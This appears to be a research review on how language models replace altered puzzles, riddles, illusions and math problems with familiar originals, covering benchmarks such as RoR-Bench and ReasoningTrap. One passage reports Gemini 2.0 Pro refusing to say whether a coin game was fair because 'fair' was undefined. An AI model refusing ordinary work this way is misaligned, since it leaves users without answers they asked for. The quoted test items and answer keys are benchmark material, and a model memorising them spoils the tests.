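| Phi 4 | 32.2 | 38.3 | 9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 49.7 | 56.4 | 10 |
| InternLM | 26.8 | 36.9 | 15 |

The prompt also told the model to read the problem twice, solve it step by step, and check at the end that it had answered the question actually asked. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues say that the steps and the prohibitions worked better together than either did alone, but the gains in the table are for the whole prompt. Reading the question twice might have helped as much as the ban on assumptions. The researchers also refined the wording by testing it on benchmark problems. If those overlapped with the 149 variants, the gains would be larger than on new puzzles.

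Even with the longer prompt, four of the five models failed on more than 60 percent of the variants. Jang and colleagues likewise found that adding a note that a problem contained no typos reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

### Edits that read like mistakes

Mistakes on some variants are understandable. In a standard puzzle, three ants start at the corners of a triangle, and each picks a direction at random. The chance that at least two collide is 3/4, because they avoid each other only if all three go the same way round, which happens in 2 of the 8 possible cases. The variant instead has the sentence "All the ants randomly pick the clockwise direction", and the intended answer is zero. GPT, Gemini and Claude models all answered 3/4, and one response explicitly interpreted the phrase as "randomly pick a direction".

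That is substitution by the definition used so far, but it may also be a good guess. Nobody can pick at random from one option, so "randomly" looks like a leftover from the original. Somebody who means the standard puzzle could easily produce this sentence through careless editing, while somebody who means the plain question would probably just write that all the ants walk clockwise. The second factor in the odds formula therefore gives little reason to abandon the familiar reading. The puzzle about the boat with a 300 kg limit doesn't have this problem, because its wording makes sense as it stands.

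A variant of a puzzle about a dog has a different flaw, which is that a reader could think of more than one answer. The dog crosses a river in heavy rain without a bridge and without getting its fur wet. In the usual version, the river is frozen. The variant adds that the day is hot, which makes ice unlikely, and the expected answer is that the dog is bald. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge such problems and rewrote 43 of the more open-ended variants to narrow the choice. This one became a question about which is more likely, a frozen river or a bald dog.

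### Reversed and impossible puzzles

*Misguided Attention* (2024), a public collection compiled by the GitHub user cpldcpu, contains dozens of altered puzzles, many suggested by other people. The simplest edits remove the difficulty. In one puzzle, a runaway trolley is heading for five people who are already dead. In another, a man and a sheep want to cross a river in a boat that holds them both. An edit can also reverse the right answer or make a puzzle impossible.

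One of the reversed puzzles alters the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat, and the contestant does better to switch to the remaining door. In the altered version, two doors hide cars and one hides a donkey, and the host reveals a car. The contestant should stay, because there is a 2/3 chance that the first pick was a car, in which case the remaining door hides the donkey. The prompt doesn't say whether the host knew what was behind the door he opened, but if he chose it at random, staying and switching are equally good. According to cpldcpu, most models give a strategy for winning the donkey.

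In one of the impossible puzzles, the task is to measure exactly 4 liters using a 6-liter jug and a 12-liter jug. This can't be done, because filling, emptying and pouring can only produce multiples of 6 liters. According to cpldcpu, most models try various combinations of pouring without first checking whether any could work. Impossible puzzles have an advantage for testing because a model that invents a solution has plainly not worked through the puzzle, whereas a model can reach the right answer to a trivial puzzle by an unnecessarily long method.

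The collection's notes, from January 2025, are one person's observations, and contributors naturally suggest prompts that a model has just failed. cpldcpu writes that models have improved steadily, especially since o1 introduced reasoning that lets a model correct its earlier mistakes. cpldcpu compares the failures to the Einstellung effect, in which people recognize a familiar kind of problem and apply a practiced routine that no longer suits it.

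### Logic grids with clues removed

These collections all begin with puzzles that models know well. Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, report a contrary result. They used 48 published logic-grid puzzles, each with a single solution, in which clues such as "Eric is in the second house" determine where each person lives and their nationality and favorite sport. They removed clues until two, three or four solutions were possible, and told the models that some clues were missing and that any arrangement that fitted the rest was acceptable. The original solution always remained possible, so a model that remembered it might be expected to give it more often than the others.

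Three open models, Qwen3-1.7B, Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct and gpt-oss-20b, answered each puzzle 32 times. On puzzles with four solutions, a model's most frequent answer made up 65 to 78 percent of its valid ones, compared with about 35 percent if it had chosen at random.

But the favorites were not especially likely to be the original solutions. Hou and Tang shuffled the clues and the lists of names, nationalities and so on for every request. They then compared how often each model gave the original solution with how often it would be expected to, given the shuffled order and no memory of the puzzle. The differences were +0.5, 0.0 and +0.6 percentage points, with margins of error of five or six points either way, so the test rules out a strong preference for the original solution but not a weak one.

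Without the shuffling, two models often had the same favorite answer. The published solution made up 33 percent of these shared favorites, less than the 42 percent expected by chance, so the agreement doesn't suggest that both models had learned it. The order of the options did affect the answers. When Hou and Tang reversed the order in which a prompt listed the possible values, the share of answers matching the solution favored by the new order rose by 33 to 41 percentage points. The models behaved roughly as if they tried the options in the order given and stopped at the first arrangement that worked.

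This doesn't contradict the Unpuzzles results, because the tests differ. In Hou and Tang's test, the original solution is still correct after the edit, so they measured whether models favor it over other correct answers, not whether models give it when it is wrong. They also told the models that the puzzle had been changed, so nothing suggested that the change was a mistake. It is unknown whether the three models had seen these puzzles in training.

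### Fame and exposure

If the models had seen the logic grids in training, the result would suggest that publication alone isn't enough to make a model favor an old answer. Malek and colleagues told their editors to pick puzzles that language models could readily solve, and many of the 97 puzzles appear on several websites. A logic grid from a research dataset may appear online only a few times, among many others with the same houses and similar clues. Repetition helps models memorize text, so they may remember the chameleon puzzle well and any individual grid hardly at all.

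The models and the prompts also differed, so fame is only one possible explanation. A direct test would be to edit puzzles ranging from famous to obscure in the same way, without checking which edits fool a model, and measure whether models reuse the old solution more often when more copies of the puzzle are online. ChatGPT wrote some of the original Phantom Recall puzzles by imitating existing riddles, and people then edited them. Those puzzles should be less famous than the ones from Wikipedia, so scoring the variants of each group separately could provide a rough version of this test.

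Exposure to puzzles may also teach a model a method instead of a particular answer. People usually solve logic grids by eliminating possibilities one by one, and this still works after someone removes a few clues. A model could therefore have practiced on thousands of grids and still make no visible error on an edited one. In river-crossing puzzles, ferrying people back and forth is just as well practiced, but it gives the wrong answer once everyone fits in the boat.

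## Riddles with the trick removed

A small change of wording can affect a riddle more than a logic grid, because a riddle's answer depends on one trick that the change can make useless. Fascendini and colleagues took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each so that a literal answer would be correct, keeping the format and roughly the same length. The table shows three pairs of original and edited riddles, slightly reworded.

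| Genuine riddle | Answer | Altered riddle | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A horse on a 5-meter rope has food 15 meters away. How does it reach the food? | Nobody tied the other end of the rope | A horse on a 5-meter rope tied to a post has food 3 meters away. How does it reach the food? | The rope is long enough |
| Six people each take an egg from a basket of six. How can one egg still be in the basket? | The last person took the basket too | Five people each take an egg from a basket of six. How can one egg still be in the basket? | Nobody took the sixth egg |
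| What has keys but can't open locks? | A piano | What has keys and can open locks? | A locksmith, or anyone with keys |

### Opposite results for models and people

The researchers sent every item to nine models ten times, each time as a separate request for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers and classified each one as *literal* or *inventive*, meaning that it relied on a trick such as wordplay or an unusual reading. A person who independently coded 240 of the responses mostly agreed with Claude.

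On average, the models got 84.9 percent of the genuine riddles right and 50.7 percent of the altered ones. A group of 100 adults at Princeton University got 50.5 and 80.5 percent right. Across both kinds, models averaged 67.9 percent and people 65.8 percent, so a single overall score would have hidden the difference.

The last column of the next table shows the share of the genuine riddles that each model could finish almost word for word in a separate memory test.

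| Model | Genuine (% correct) | Altered (% correct) | Riddles recited (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 | 43 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5 | 50.7 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4 | 50.4 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3 | 47.0 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3 | 46.1 | 27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0 | 39.3 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 | 43 |

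Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on the genuine riddles and lowest on the altered ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro did almost as well on the genuine riddles but lost only 10 points on the altered ones, while every other model lost at least 17. Newer models did not generally do better, since GPT-5.4 scored slightly below GPT-4.1 on the altered riddles.

Fascendini and colleagues report that no model used extended reasoning. They switched it off for Qwen, whose requests kept timing out, and ran the others on their default settings. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how often these models would fail with extended reasoning. If Gemini 3.1 Pro did some reasoning by default, that might explain part of its lead, but Gemini 2.5 Pro also ran on default settings and lost 47 points.

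### How the wrong answers went wrong

Whether models answered altered riddles correctly depended largely on which reading they chose. They gave inventive answers 49.7 percent of the time and were wrong 49.3 percent of the time, and 90.8 percent of their errors were inventive. So out of every 100 answers, about 50 relied on a trick, and about 45 of those were wrong, compared with only about 5 of the 50 literal answers.

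When models took an altered riddle literally, they therefore nearly always solved it. This suggests that when they failed, they usually had the ability to solve the altered riddle but answered the familiar one instead, although the riddles they read literally may have been the easier ones.

The coding recorded what kind of reasoning a model used, but not whether its wrong answer matched the original riddle's. Inventive errors therefore include both repeating the old answer, such as saying that a piano can open locks, and making up a new pun. The 90.8 percent covers both, so it is strong evidence that models treated plain questions as riddles, but weaker evidence that they substituted the original riddle.

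The two categories are also hard to apply to some items. One riddle mentions a railroad crossing and asks, "Can you spell that without any R's?" The answer is to spell the word "that". The altered version asks the same question about T's, and the official answer is no, because "that" contains a T. This answer counts as literal, although it uses the same wordplay as the original. Five of the genuine riddles also have official answers that count as literal. For example, one asks what looks and acts like a cat but isn't one, and the answer is a kitten.

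### Scoring and the wording of the questions

Before collecting data, the researchers registered a plan to accept only one answer to each item. They then found that some items had other valid answers. For example, three girls who share an umbrella might stay dry because it isn't raining or because the umbrella is big. For their main results, the researchers also accepted answers from a list of alternatives.

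The reversal also appears without this change. Under the original plan, people scored 36.7 percent on the genuine riddles and 77.4 percent on the altered ones, while all nine models did worse on the altered ones.

Even the permissive list seems to omit some valid answers. In one genuine riddle, two fathers and two sons catch three fish and have one each, because they are a grandfather, a father and a son. The altered version has four fish, and the official answer is that there are four people. But three people could also have one fish each with one left over, so the original answer still fits, though the answer key doesn't accept it.

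The questions also suggest a trick. By a count of the printed items, nine of the 30 altered riddles ask how something is possible, and ten more ask the solver to identify a mystery person or thing, usually with "What am I?" People normally ask how something is possible only when it seems impossible. One altered riddle describes a boat filled with people, adds that there is more than one person on board, and asks how that is possible. The expected answer is that the boat is full of people, but a reader might well suspect the question has some other point.

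A plain version of each question would have helped separate these influences. If a model can say whether a horse on a 5-meter rope can reach food 3 meters away, but invents a trick when asked how the horse did it, the riddle's form caused the error. Malek and colleagues' retold puzzles served a similar purpose, but Fascendini and colleagues had no equivalent. The wording can't fully explain the models' errors, though, because people read the same questions and gave inventive answers to only 11.6 percent of the altered ones.

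The conditions differed slightly for people and models. Each participant answered three genuine and three altered riddles in random order, so someone who had just seen an altered riddle might have been more likely to notice the next one. The models received each riddle separately.

Most participants also seem to have been new to the riddles, since the researchers excluded only eight of the 600 answers because the participant already knew the riddle. The models had memorized many of them almost word for word. The study therefore doesn't show how well people do on an altered riddle when they have memorized the original.

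### What a model remembers and what it gets wrong

The researchers measured this knowledge by giving each model the first 40 percent of a genuine riddle's words and asking it to continue exactly as the original did. In a pilot, the first 20 percent was often too short to identify the riddle. With 60 percent, most of the remaining text was a stock closing question that a model could guess.

They scored each continuation from 0 to 1 by the longest sequence of words it shared, in order, with the real one. A score of at least 0.8 counted as almost word for word. All nine models finished the riddle about an echo, which speaks without a mouth and hears without ears, but there were some less common riddles that none of them could finish.

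A model that recalled a riddle better was more likely to solve it and less likely to solve its altered version. When recall was one standard deviation higher (a typical amount of variation), the odds of a correct answer were multiplied by 1.43 for the genuine riddle and by 0.76 for the altered one. These multipliers are called *odds ratios*. If a model solves an altered riddle 50.7 percent of the time, its odds are about 1.03 to 1, and multiplying by 0.76 gives 0.78 to 1, or about 44 percent. The same rise in recall would take a genuine riddle from 84.9 percent to about 89 percent.

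These opposite associations fit the idea that a remembered answer helps with the original riddle and interferes when the question changes. If good recall were only a sign of a more capable model or an easier topic, it should go with higher accuracy on both versions.

These results do not establish that memory caused the errors. Famous riddles may also have a more recognizable form than obscure ones, or become odder questions when the trick is removed. The estimated effect is also only about 7 points, compared with an average gap of 34 points between genuine and altered riddles. The effect may be small partly because the test measures memory for wording. A model can have learned that the horse's rope is loose without being able to recite the riddle, and Qwen closely paraphrased many riddles but recited only one.

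Remembering the original riddles also doesn't determine how well a model solves altered versions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recited equally many riddles, but Claude solved 35 percent of the altered versions and Gemini solved 86 percent. Models that recited fewer riddles tended to solve more of the altered ones, and this pattern is clearer without Gemini. Among the other eight models, the three that recited the fewest riddles had the three highest scores on the altered versions.

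Researchers could test for causation by training two copies of a model, one with a set of riddles in its training data and one without, and comparing them on altered versions of those riddles.

### Is it a mistake to expect a trick?

Fascendini and colleagues argue that even if expecting a trick is statistically rational, the models still don't evaluate the content. That slightly overstates their results. The models gave inventive answers to 82.7 percent of the genuine riddles and 49.7 percent of the altered ones, so the changed words did have an effect. The researchers estimate that for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share of inventive answers fell from about 98 to 3 percent.

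The odds formula gives a stronger reply, which is that having good reason to expect a trick doesn't justify ignoring the wording. A solver can check the trick answer against the question, and a piano fails because it can't open locks. The permissive scoring gave credit for some trick answers that passed this check, and about nine in ten still counted as wrong. A few of these may have been valid answers missing from the list, like the one about the fish. The rest can't be defended as sound inferences about the question asked, though they could still reflect a guess that the user had misquoted the riddle.

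### Practiced solutions in people

People also carry over old solutions, and psychologists have tested this by controlling how much practice participants get. In experiments that Abraham Luchins published in 1942, participants used three jars of known sizes to measure out a given amount of water. They first solved several problems that all needed the same long method: fill jar B, then pour off enough to fill jar A once and jar C twice. Later problems had a shorter solution. The examples below come from a version in *Mind the Trap* (Greenberg, Reiner and Meiran, 2012).

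| Type of problem | Jars A, B and C | Target | Long method, B − A − 2C | Short method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 21, 127, 3 | 100 | 100 | none |
| Both methods work | 15, 39, 3 | 18 | 18 | A + C = 18 |
| Only the short method works | 14, 39, 8 | 6 | 9 | A − C = 6 |

*On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving* (Shulman, 1951) reports that college freshmen in one of Luchins's studies used the long method in 77 percent of their solutions to the first two problems that a short method could also solve. *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* reports that many participants who had practiced the long method said there was no solution to the problem that only the short method could solve. People who had not practiced solved it easily.

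In *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, Crooks and McNeil (2009) randomly assigned 81 undergraduates to solve between 0 and 40 practice problems.

| Practice problems | Used the short method on both of the first two problems that allowed it (%) | Solved the problem that required it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76 | 95 |
| 1 | 22 | 89 |
| 5 | 27 | 100 |
| 10 | 0 | 100 |
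| 20 | 12 | 75 |
| 40 | 7 | 43 |

The groups were small, so individual percentages are rough, but the overall decline is clear. Because the amount of practice was assigned at random, the practice must have caused the decline. The memory test on riddles can't support a conclusion this strong.

The last column is the closer parallel to an altered riddle, because there the familiar long method gives a wrong answer. Using the long method when both work is only inefficient, and Shulman argues that it may even save time, since a practiced person can apply it in seconds and might take longer to find the shortcut. When the long method failed, most people abandoned it unless they had practiced it a great deal.

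Someone who has just solved 40 problems by one method has good reason to expect it to work on the next. The models, however, received each altered riddle with no others before it, and their practice came from training.

People gave few trick answers to the altered riddles, but most of them had never seen the originals. The water-jar results show that people who have practiced a solution do carry it over to new problems. A fairer comparison would teach participants the original riddles first and test them on the altered ones later.

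### Illusions that aren't there

The riddle study follows a similar experiment with pictures. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length appear unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. For *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) drew a version in which one line really was much longer. He also made look-alikes of nine other illusions, including a picture that was plainly a duck in place of the figure that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit. He then showed the pictures to models that accept images and asked simple questions, such as which line was longer.

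GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini treated most of the look-alikes as illusions. For example, a model might answer that two visibly different lines were the same length and only seemed to differ. When Ullman began the question with "In the following visual illusion", the models treated nearly all of the look-alikes as illusions. This result is weaker evidence, because the user has stated that the picture is an illusion, and treating it as one might be reasonable.

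Ullman also included simpler pictures to check that the models could judge properties such as length and brightness. To his surprise, the same three models sometimes described these as illusions too. He concludes that the models probably match an image to similar ones from training, and he compares the result to language models' failures on altered puzzles. He grants that a person who knows the illusions might make the same mistake when glancing at a look-alike, but expects that they would correct it on a closer look.

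Later work suggests that the problem has shrunk but not disappeared. In *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*, Wang and Wang (2026) found that models still overwhelmingly report a classic illusion whether or not someone has altered the image. They suspect that the training data contain many more real illusions than altered ones.

Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 on 300 new drawings based on 25 illusions. Some drawings left out the parts that cause the illusion and had a real difference of 10 percent, such as in the length of two lines. On these, Haiku identified the larger side 77 percent of the time without extended reasoning and every time with it, while Sonnet was right at least 99 percent of the time either way. This test is easier than Ullman's, because his lines still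 had their misleading arrowheads.

For five figures, however, one or both models answered as if the illusion were present when it was not. One was the Kanizsa triangle, in which three notched discs seem to mark the corners of a white triangle. Watanabe turned the notches outward, which removes the effect, but the models still reported a triangle at least 90 percent of the time. Three discs do form a triangle in a loose sense, so that answer could be defended. The Ouchi pattern is a clearer case. The models nearly always said that it moved, even in a version without the contrast that makes it seem to shimmer. In a check before the main experiment, summaries of the models' reasoning mentioned the illusion and its typical answer before the models gave their own answers.

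Images allow a remedy that text does not, which is to edit the picture to weaken the misleading context. In *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding*, Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this to each picture, for example by isolating colors or adding reference lines. They also told Claude Opus 4.6 how to compare what it saw and took a majority vote over five answers. The model got 90.5 percent of 630 test images right, but this score doesn't show how much each step contributed.

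Changing the question may also help. On drawings that did contain an illusion, the models Watanabe tested often gave the illusory answer when asked how something looked. When asked what was physically true, Haiku gave the illusory answer 13 percent of the time without extended reasoning and 3 percent with it, and Sonnet did so less than 1 percent of the time. Fascendini and colleagues used the same instructions for every riddle, so we don't know whether asking for a literal answer would help as much with riddles.

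## Mathematics problems with one changed condition

Mathematics problems suit the study of substitution because their solutions have steps, so a reader can find the line where a model's working stops matching the problem. They also help test whether a long chain of working makes a model take account of the changed words, which the riddle study left open. Reasoning models did better than most ordinary ones on Unpuzzles and Phantom Recall, but the models compared also differed in other ways.

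### A boat that drifts downstream

A boat that sails at 15 km/h in still water spends 8 hours traveling downstream from A to B in a 3 km/h current. How long does it take to return? In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) changed one word of this exercise so that the boat spends the 8 hours "drifting", which means it moves only at the speed of the current. The table compares the working of OpenAI's o1 with a solution to the altered problem.

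| Step | o1's working | Working that follows the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Restate the problem | Boat 15 km/h, current 3 km/h, 8 hours from A to B | The same, and the boat drifts |
| Speed downstream | 15 + 3 = 18 km/h | 3 km/h |
| Distance | 18 × 8 = 144 km | 3 × 8 = 24 km |
| Speed upstream | 15 − 3 = 12 km/h | 15 − 3 = 12 km/h |
| Time to return | 144 ÷ 12 = 12 hours | 24 ÷ 12 = 2 hours |

When o1 restates the problem, it leaves out the word "drifting", and in the next line it adds the boat's own speed to the current's. The rest of the arithmetic is correct for the original exercise and gives its answer, 12 hours, so someone checking the solution would have to reread the question to find the mistake.

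o1 also failed when the altered word was "floating", but it noticed the change when the problem used both words. Two odd words are less likely to be a slip, but these were single conversations, and two words are also simply harder to overlook than one.

### Matched pairs of school problems

The boat problem illustrates the items in RoR-Bench, a Chinese-language collection of 158 pairs of text problems and 57 pairs of questions about images. Seventeen people gathered simple problems from the internet, mostly brain teasers and children's puzzles, and altered each one so that it required a different idea to solve, had only one reasonable answer, and kept as much of the original wording as possible. Changing a speed from 30 to 60 km/h did not count, because models handle new numbers well. Six moderators checked the pairs.

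Each model answered every text problem five times, and GPT-4o marked the answers against the key. The table covers 13 of the 25 model settings that Yan and colleagues tested. The warning in the last two columns was that the problems were guaranteed to be correct and that the model should follow their literal meaning.

| Model | Original (% correct) | Altered (% correct) | Loss (points) | Altered, with warning | Original, with warning |
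|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan Turbo-S | 86.1 | 19.4 | 66.7 | 17.3 | 86.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 86.5 | 22.7 | 63.8 | 26.3 | 86.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 86.0 | 24.9 | 61.0 | 31.0 | 87.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 81.9 | 20.9 | 61.0 | 31.9 | 44.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, reasoning on | 81.9 | 23.8 | 58.1 | 27.2 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, reasoning off | 73.7 | 21.4 | 52.3 | 27.5 | 61.8 |
| o1 | 86.1 | 29.9 | 56.2 | 41.0 | 86.2 |
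| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning on | 80.0 | 25.1 | 55.0 | 29.2 | 79.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off | 77.3 | 26.8 | 50.5 | 35.4 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 80.9 | 26.6 | 54.3 | 37.2 | 79.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 71.9 | 18.7 | 53.2 | 27.3 | 71.4 |
| GPT-4o | 72.9 | 21.3 | 51.7 | 27.9 | 68.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35.3 | 13.2 | 22.2 | 13.5 | 36.2 |

Scores fell by an average of 52 points across all 25 settings. The drop is partly due to the researchers picking originals that leading models could solve. As with Phantom Recall, the scores don't show how many of the errors were substitutions.

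Two models in the table were tested with extended reasoning both on and off. Reasoning raised both models' scores on the original problems. It made almost no difference on the altered ones, raising Gemini's score by 2.4 points and lowering Claude's by 1.8. All the models in the table date from early 2025 or before, and current ones may do much better.

The warning raised scores on the altered problems by about five points on average, and o1 gained eleven. Like the note about typos that Jang and colleagues tried, it prevented only some of the errors. It also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems by almost half, because the model became too literal. When asked whether a coin game was fair, Gemini replied that the problem did not define "fair" and that it could not answer.

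Examples helped more than the warning alone. Yan and colleagues showed the model the original problem with its solution, then gave it the altered problem with the warning. This raised o1's score from 29.9 to 49.4 percent, and nine leading models gained 12.5 points on average. The same nine models gained about 10 points when they were instead shown five other altered problems with solutions and given no warning. The second method is more practical, because a user who could supply the original problem would already know what had changed.

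GPT-4o, which marked the answers, needed a firm instruction to treat the answer key as correct. Without it, GPT-4o questioned the problem instead of the model's answer.

GPT-4.5, o1 and GPT-4o scored highest on the original images, between 87 and 91 percent, and lowest on the altered ones, between 15 and 19 percent. According to Yan and colleagues, these models were much more likely to name the famous visual effect that the image came from. This hints at the cause of the errors. Naming the effect retrieves the standard answer, which is correct only for the original image.

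### Problems that have no solution

The change made 32 of the altered text problems impossible to solve. One asks which way the smoke blows from an electric locomotive. Without the warning, none of the nine leading models scored above 15 percent on these problems; o1 scored 13.8 percent and DeepSeek R1 scored 3.1 percent. With the warning and one solved example of another impossible problem, o1 reached 41.3 percent and GPT-4.5 rose from 13.1 to 58.1 percent, but R1 reached only 11.3 percent.

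These problems lower the overall scores slightly. Without them, o1's score on the altered problems would rise from 30 to about 34 percent.

### The same model with long and short working

Jang and colleagues tested longer reasoning more directly with ReasoningTrap, a collection of 84 altered mathematics problems and 80 altered puzzles. The mathematics problems come from the AIME, an American competition for school students, and MATH500, a set of competition-style problems.

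GPT-4o-mini proposed five unusual changes to each of 220 original problems. A second model, o4-mini, tried to solve the changed problems and rejected those that were inconsistent, unsolvable or too close to the original. A person with mathematical training then reviewed the rest, leaving 84 of the 1,100 candidates. The puzzles are variations on ten famous puzzles, changed to make the answer obvious. In one, the solver has to measure 3 gallons with jugs that hold 2, 3, 4 and 5 gallons.

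Four of the models had extended reasoning that the researchers could switch on and off. The table gives their accuracy with it off and then on. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning in both cases, so the table compares short reasoning with long reasoning.

| Model | Altered AIME (% correct) | Altered MATH500 (% correct) | Altered puzzles (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 43.4 → 29.6 | 47.1 → 30.6 | 67.7 → 37.2 |
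| Qwen3-235B | 42.7 → 20.8 | 53.5 → 23.3 | 64.5 → 38.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.2 → 46.1 | 49.8 → 48.0 | 65.9 → 65.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50.7 → 46.7 | 36.0 → 32.0 | 73.3 → 52.8 |

Every score fell, but the margins of error are about three to eight points. The two Qwen models clearly got worse on all three sets, and Claude got worse on the puzzles. Gemini's losses could be due to chance.

Reasoning training did not always hurt either. Sky-T1 and Open-Reasoner-Zero, two reasoning models that other developers built on Qwen2.5-32B, answered slightly more of the altered AIME problems correctly than the ordinary version of Qwen2.5-32B. Jang and colleagues still report that ordinary models did better in most comparisons, because they emphasize a different measure, which counts only answers whose early working reflected the new condition.

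### Taking in the condition and then dropping it

For that measure, GPT-4o-mini read the first 15 paragraphs of each answer and judged whether any part resembled the correct solution. With reasoning on, 96 percent of Qwen3-32B's answers to the puzzles passed this check, but only 38 percent of those ended correctly. Most of its wrong answers therefore included something close to the correct solution early on.

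The measure is less suited to comparing the two kinds of model. If an answer fits within 15 paragraphs, the judge sees its conclusion as well as its beginning, and a correct conclusion makes the answer more likely to pass. This favors ordinary models. The solution to an altered problem also shares some steps with the original solution, so resembling the correct solution doesn't prove that a model accounted for the new condition.

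In some answers, models replace the changed condition with the familiar one. In Fibonacci's rabbit puzzle, pairs of rabbits breed every month and their number follows the Fibonacci sequence. In the altered version, the first pair is "permanently infertile", so the number never changes. A reasoning model considered this reading but dismissed it as trivial, took the phrase to mean "temporarily infertile", and calculated the usual growth. In an altered AIME problem, *z* is explicitly defined as a positive real number, but models went back to treating it as a complex number of magnitude 4.

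Jang and colleagues describe two patterns besides input distrust, the tendency to suspect a typo. In *interpretation overload*, the model tries several readings of a plain condition and switches between them. In *partial instruction attention*, it follows only some of the instructions, usually the later or more prominent ones.

They also estimated how much of each answer came from the original problem's solution. A program converted each paragraph into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then checked whether it was closer to the original problem's solution or the altered problem's. Accuracy hardly changed until about 40 percent of the paragraphs were closer to the original solution, then fell steeply. In the reasoning models' wrong answers, these paragraphs became more common as the answer progressed. This is consistent with the models gradually returning to the familiar solution,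 but a model that has gone wrong for another reason might also fall back on familiar steps.

### Stopping the reasoning early

If a model loses track of the changed condition partway through, interrupting it might help. Jang and colleagues let Qwen3-32B write up to a fixed number of tokens, then inserted a sentence saying that time was limited and it had to answer now.

| Limit on working | Altered AIME (% correct) | Original AIME (% correct) | Altered MATH500 (% correct) | Original MATH500 (% correct) |
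|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6 | 72.8 | 30.6 | 85.5 |
| High (10,000 tokens for AIME, 6,000 for MATH500) | 36.0 | 57.4 | 34.0 | 81.0 |
| Medium (6,000 and 4,000) | 39.7 | 50.0 | 36.0 | 76.5 |
| Low (2,000 for both) | 51.5 | 28.7 | 42.0 | 68.0 |

With a tighter token limit, the model did better on the altered problems and worse on the originals. At a limit of 2,000 tokens, it solved more of the altered AIME problems than of the originals, so the altered ones seem to need less work. This weakens the argument that the model fails on them because they are more difficult.

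The limit is of little use as a remedy, because someone would have to know in advance which problems had been altered. Notes in the prompt did less harm. They left accuracy on the original problems about the same and raised accuracy on the altered MATH500 problems from 30.6 percent to between 32.0 and 40.5 percent.

By contrast, OpenAI's o4-mini scored higher when it reasoned more. Changing its reasoning-effort setting from low to high raised its accuracy from 26.5 to 38.5 percent on altered MATH500 problems and from 19.1 to 22.8 percent on altered AIME problems, though the second gain is within the margin of error. In the main comparison with ordinary models, o4-mini's scores on these two sets are identical to its low-effort scores, which may make reasoning models look worse than they would at higher effort.

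### Errors in the answer key

A model can also lose marks on these problems for a correct answer, because some of the reference answers are faulty. This is true of three of the six altered mathematics problems that Jang and colleagues print as samples.

- One asks for every *x* that makes (*x*² + 2*x* + 1) ÷ (*x*² − 1) equal to 2. The key gives 3 and −1, but −1 makes the denominator zero, so only 3 is correct.
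- Another asks for the smallest positive value of (*abc* − *def*) ÷ *ghi*, where the letters are the digits 1 to 9 and the first six are consecutive. The printed solution reaches 1/36. But (1 × 5 × 6 − 2 × 3 × 4) ÷ (7 × 8 × 9) is 6/504, or 1/84, which is smaller.
- The last asks for the least value of *a* + *b* when *b* can be any number greater than 1. No least value exists, because *b* can always be a little closer to 1.

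Six samples are too few to estimate the error rate in the whole set, but mistakes like these in the answer key could penalize longer reasoning in particular. A model that stops early may answer "3 or −1" and be marked correct, while one that checks its solutions removes −1 and is marked wrong. Some of the decline on the mathematics problems could therefore come from better answers being marked wrong. The decline on the puzzles is better evidence because their answers are much easier to verify.

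### Easy questions in a famous setting

Gema and colleagues retested tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize and found that longer reasoning did little harm, so they wrote new tasks to find out when it would be harmful. One task begins with a sentence such as "You have an apple and an orange", continues with one to five irrelevant statements about probability, and ends by asking how many fruits you have, to which the answer is always two.

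One test of reasoning length used prompts that asked for more or less reasoning. Another compared the shortest and longest of five answers to each question, using prompts that didn't mention length. In both tests, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 percent as its reasoning got longer. When the question included five irrelevant statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70 percent on its shortest answers to 30 percent on its longest.

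R1's steep decline appeared only under the second method. A model that is stuck on a problem tends to keep writing, so R1's long answers may have been a result of its difficulty rather than the cause. Opus 4's decline under the first method is stronger evidence that extra reasoning caused the errors, because the researchers controlled how much reasoning they requested.

These errors can occur without a familiar task, but another version of the test does use one. Gema and colleagues noticed that models judged a question's difficulty by its framing, so they presented equally trivial questions as famous paradoxes. An invented example is a description of two people in a room, worded like the birthday paradox, followed by the question of how many people are in the room. Opus 4 and R1 again did worse as they were told to reason more.

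OpenAI's o3, by contrast, did better when the prompt contained more irrelevant statements. Gema and colleagues suggest that the extra material made the paradox harder to recognize, so o3 paid more attention to the question itself. The accuracy scores don't show whether o3's wrong answers were the usual answers to the paradoxes. If they were, the mistakes would be substitution. Otherwise, o3 may only have expected a hard question and overcomplicated an easy one.

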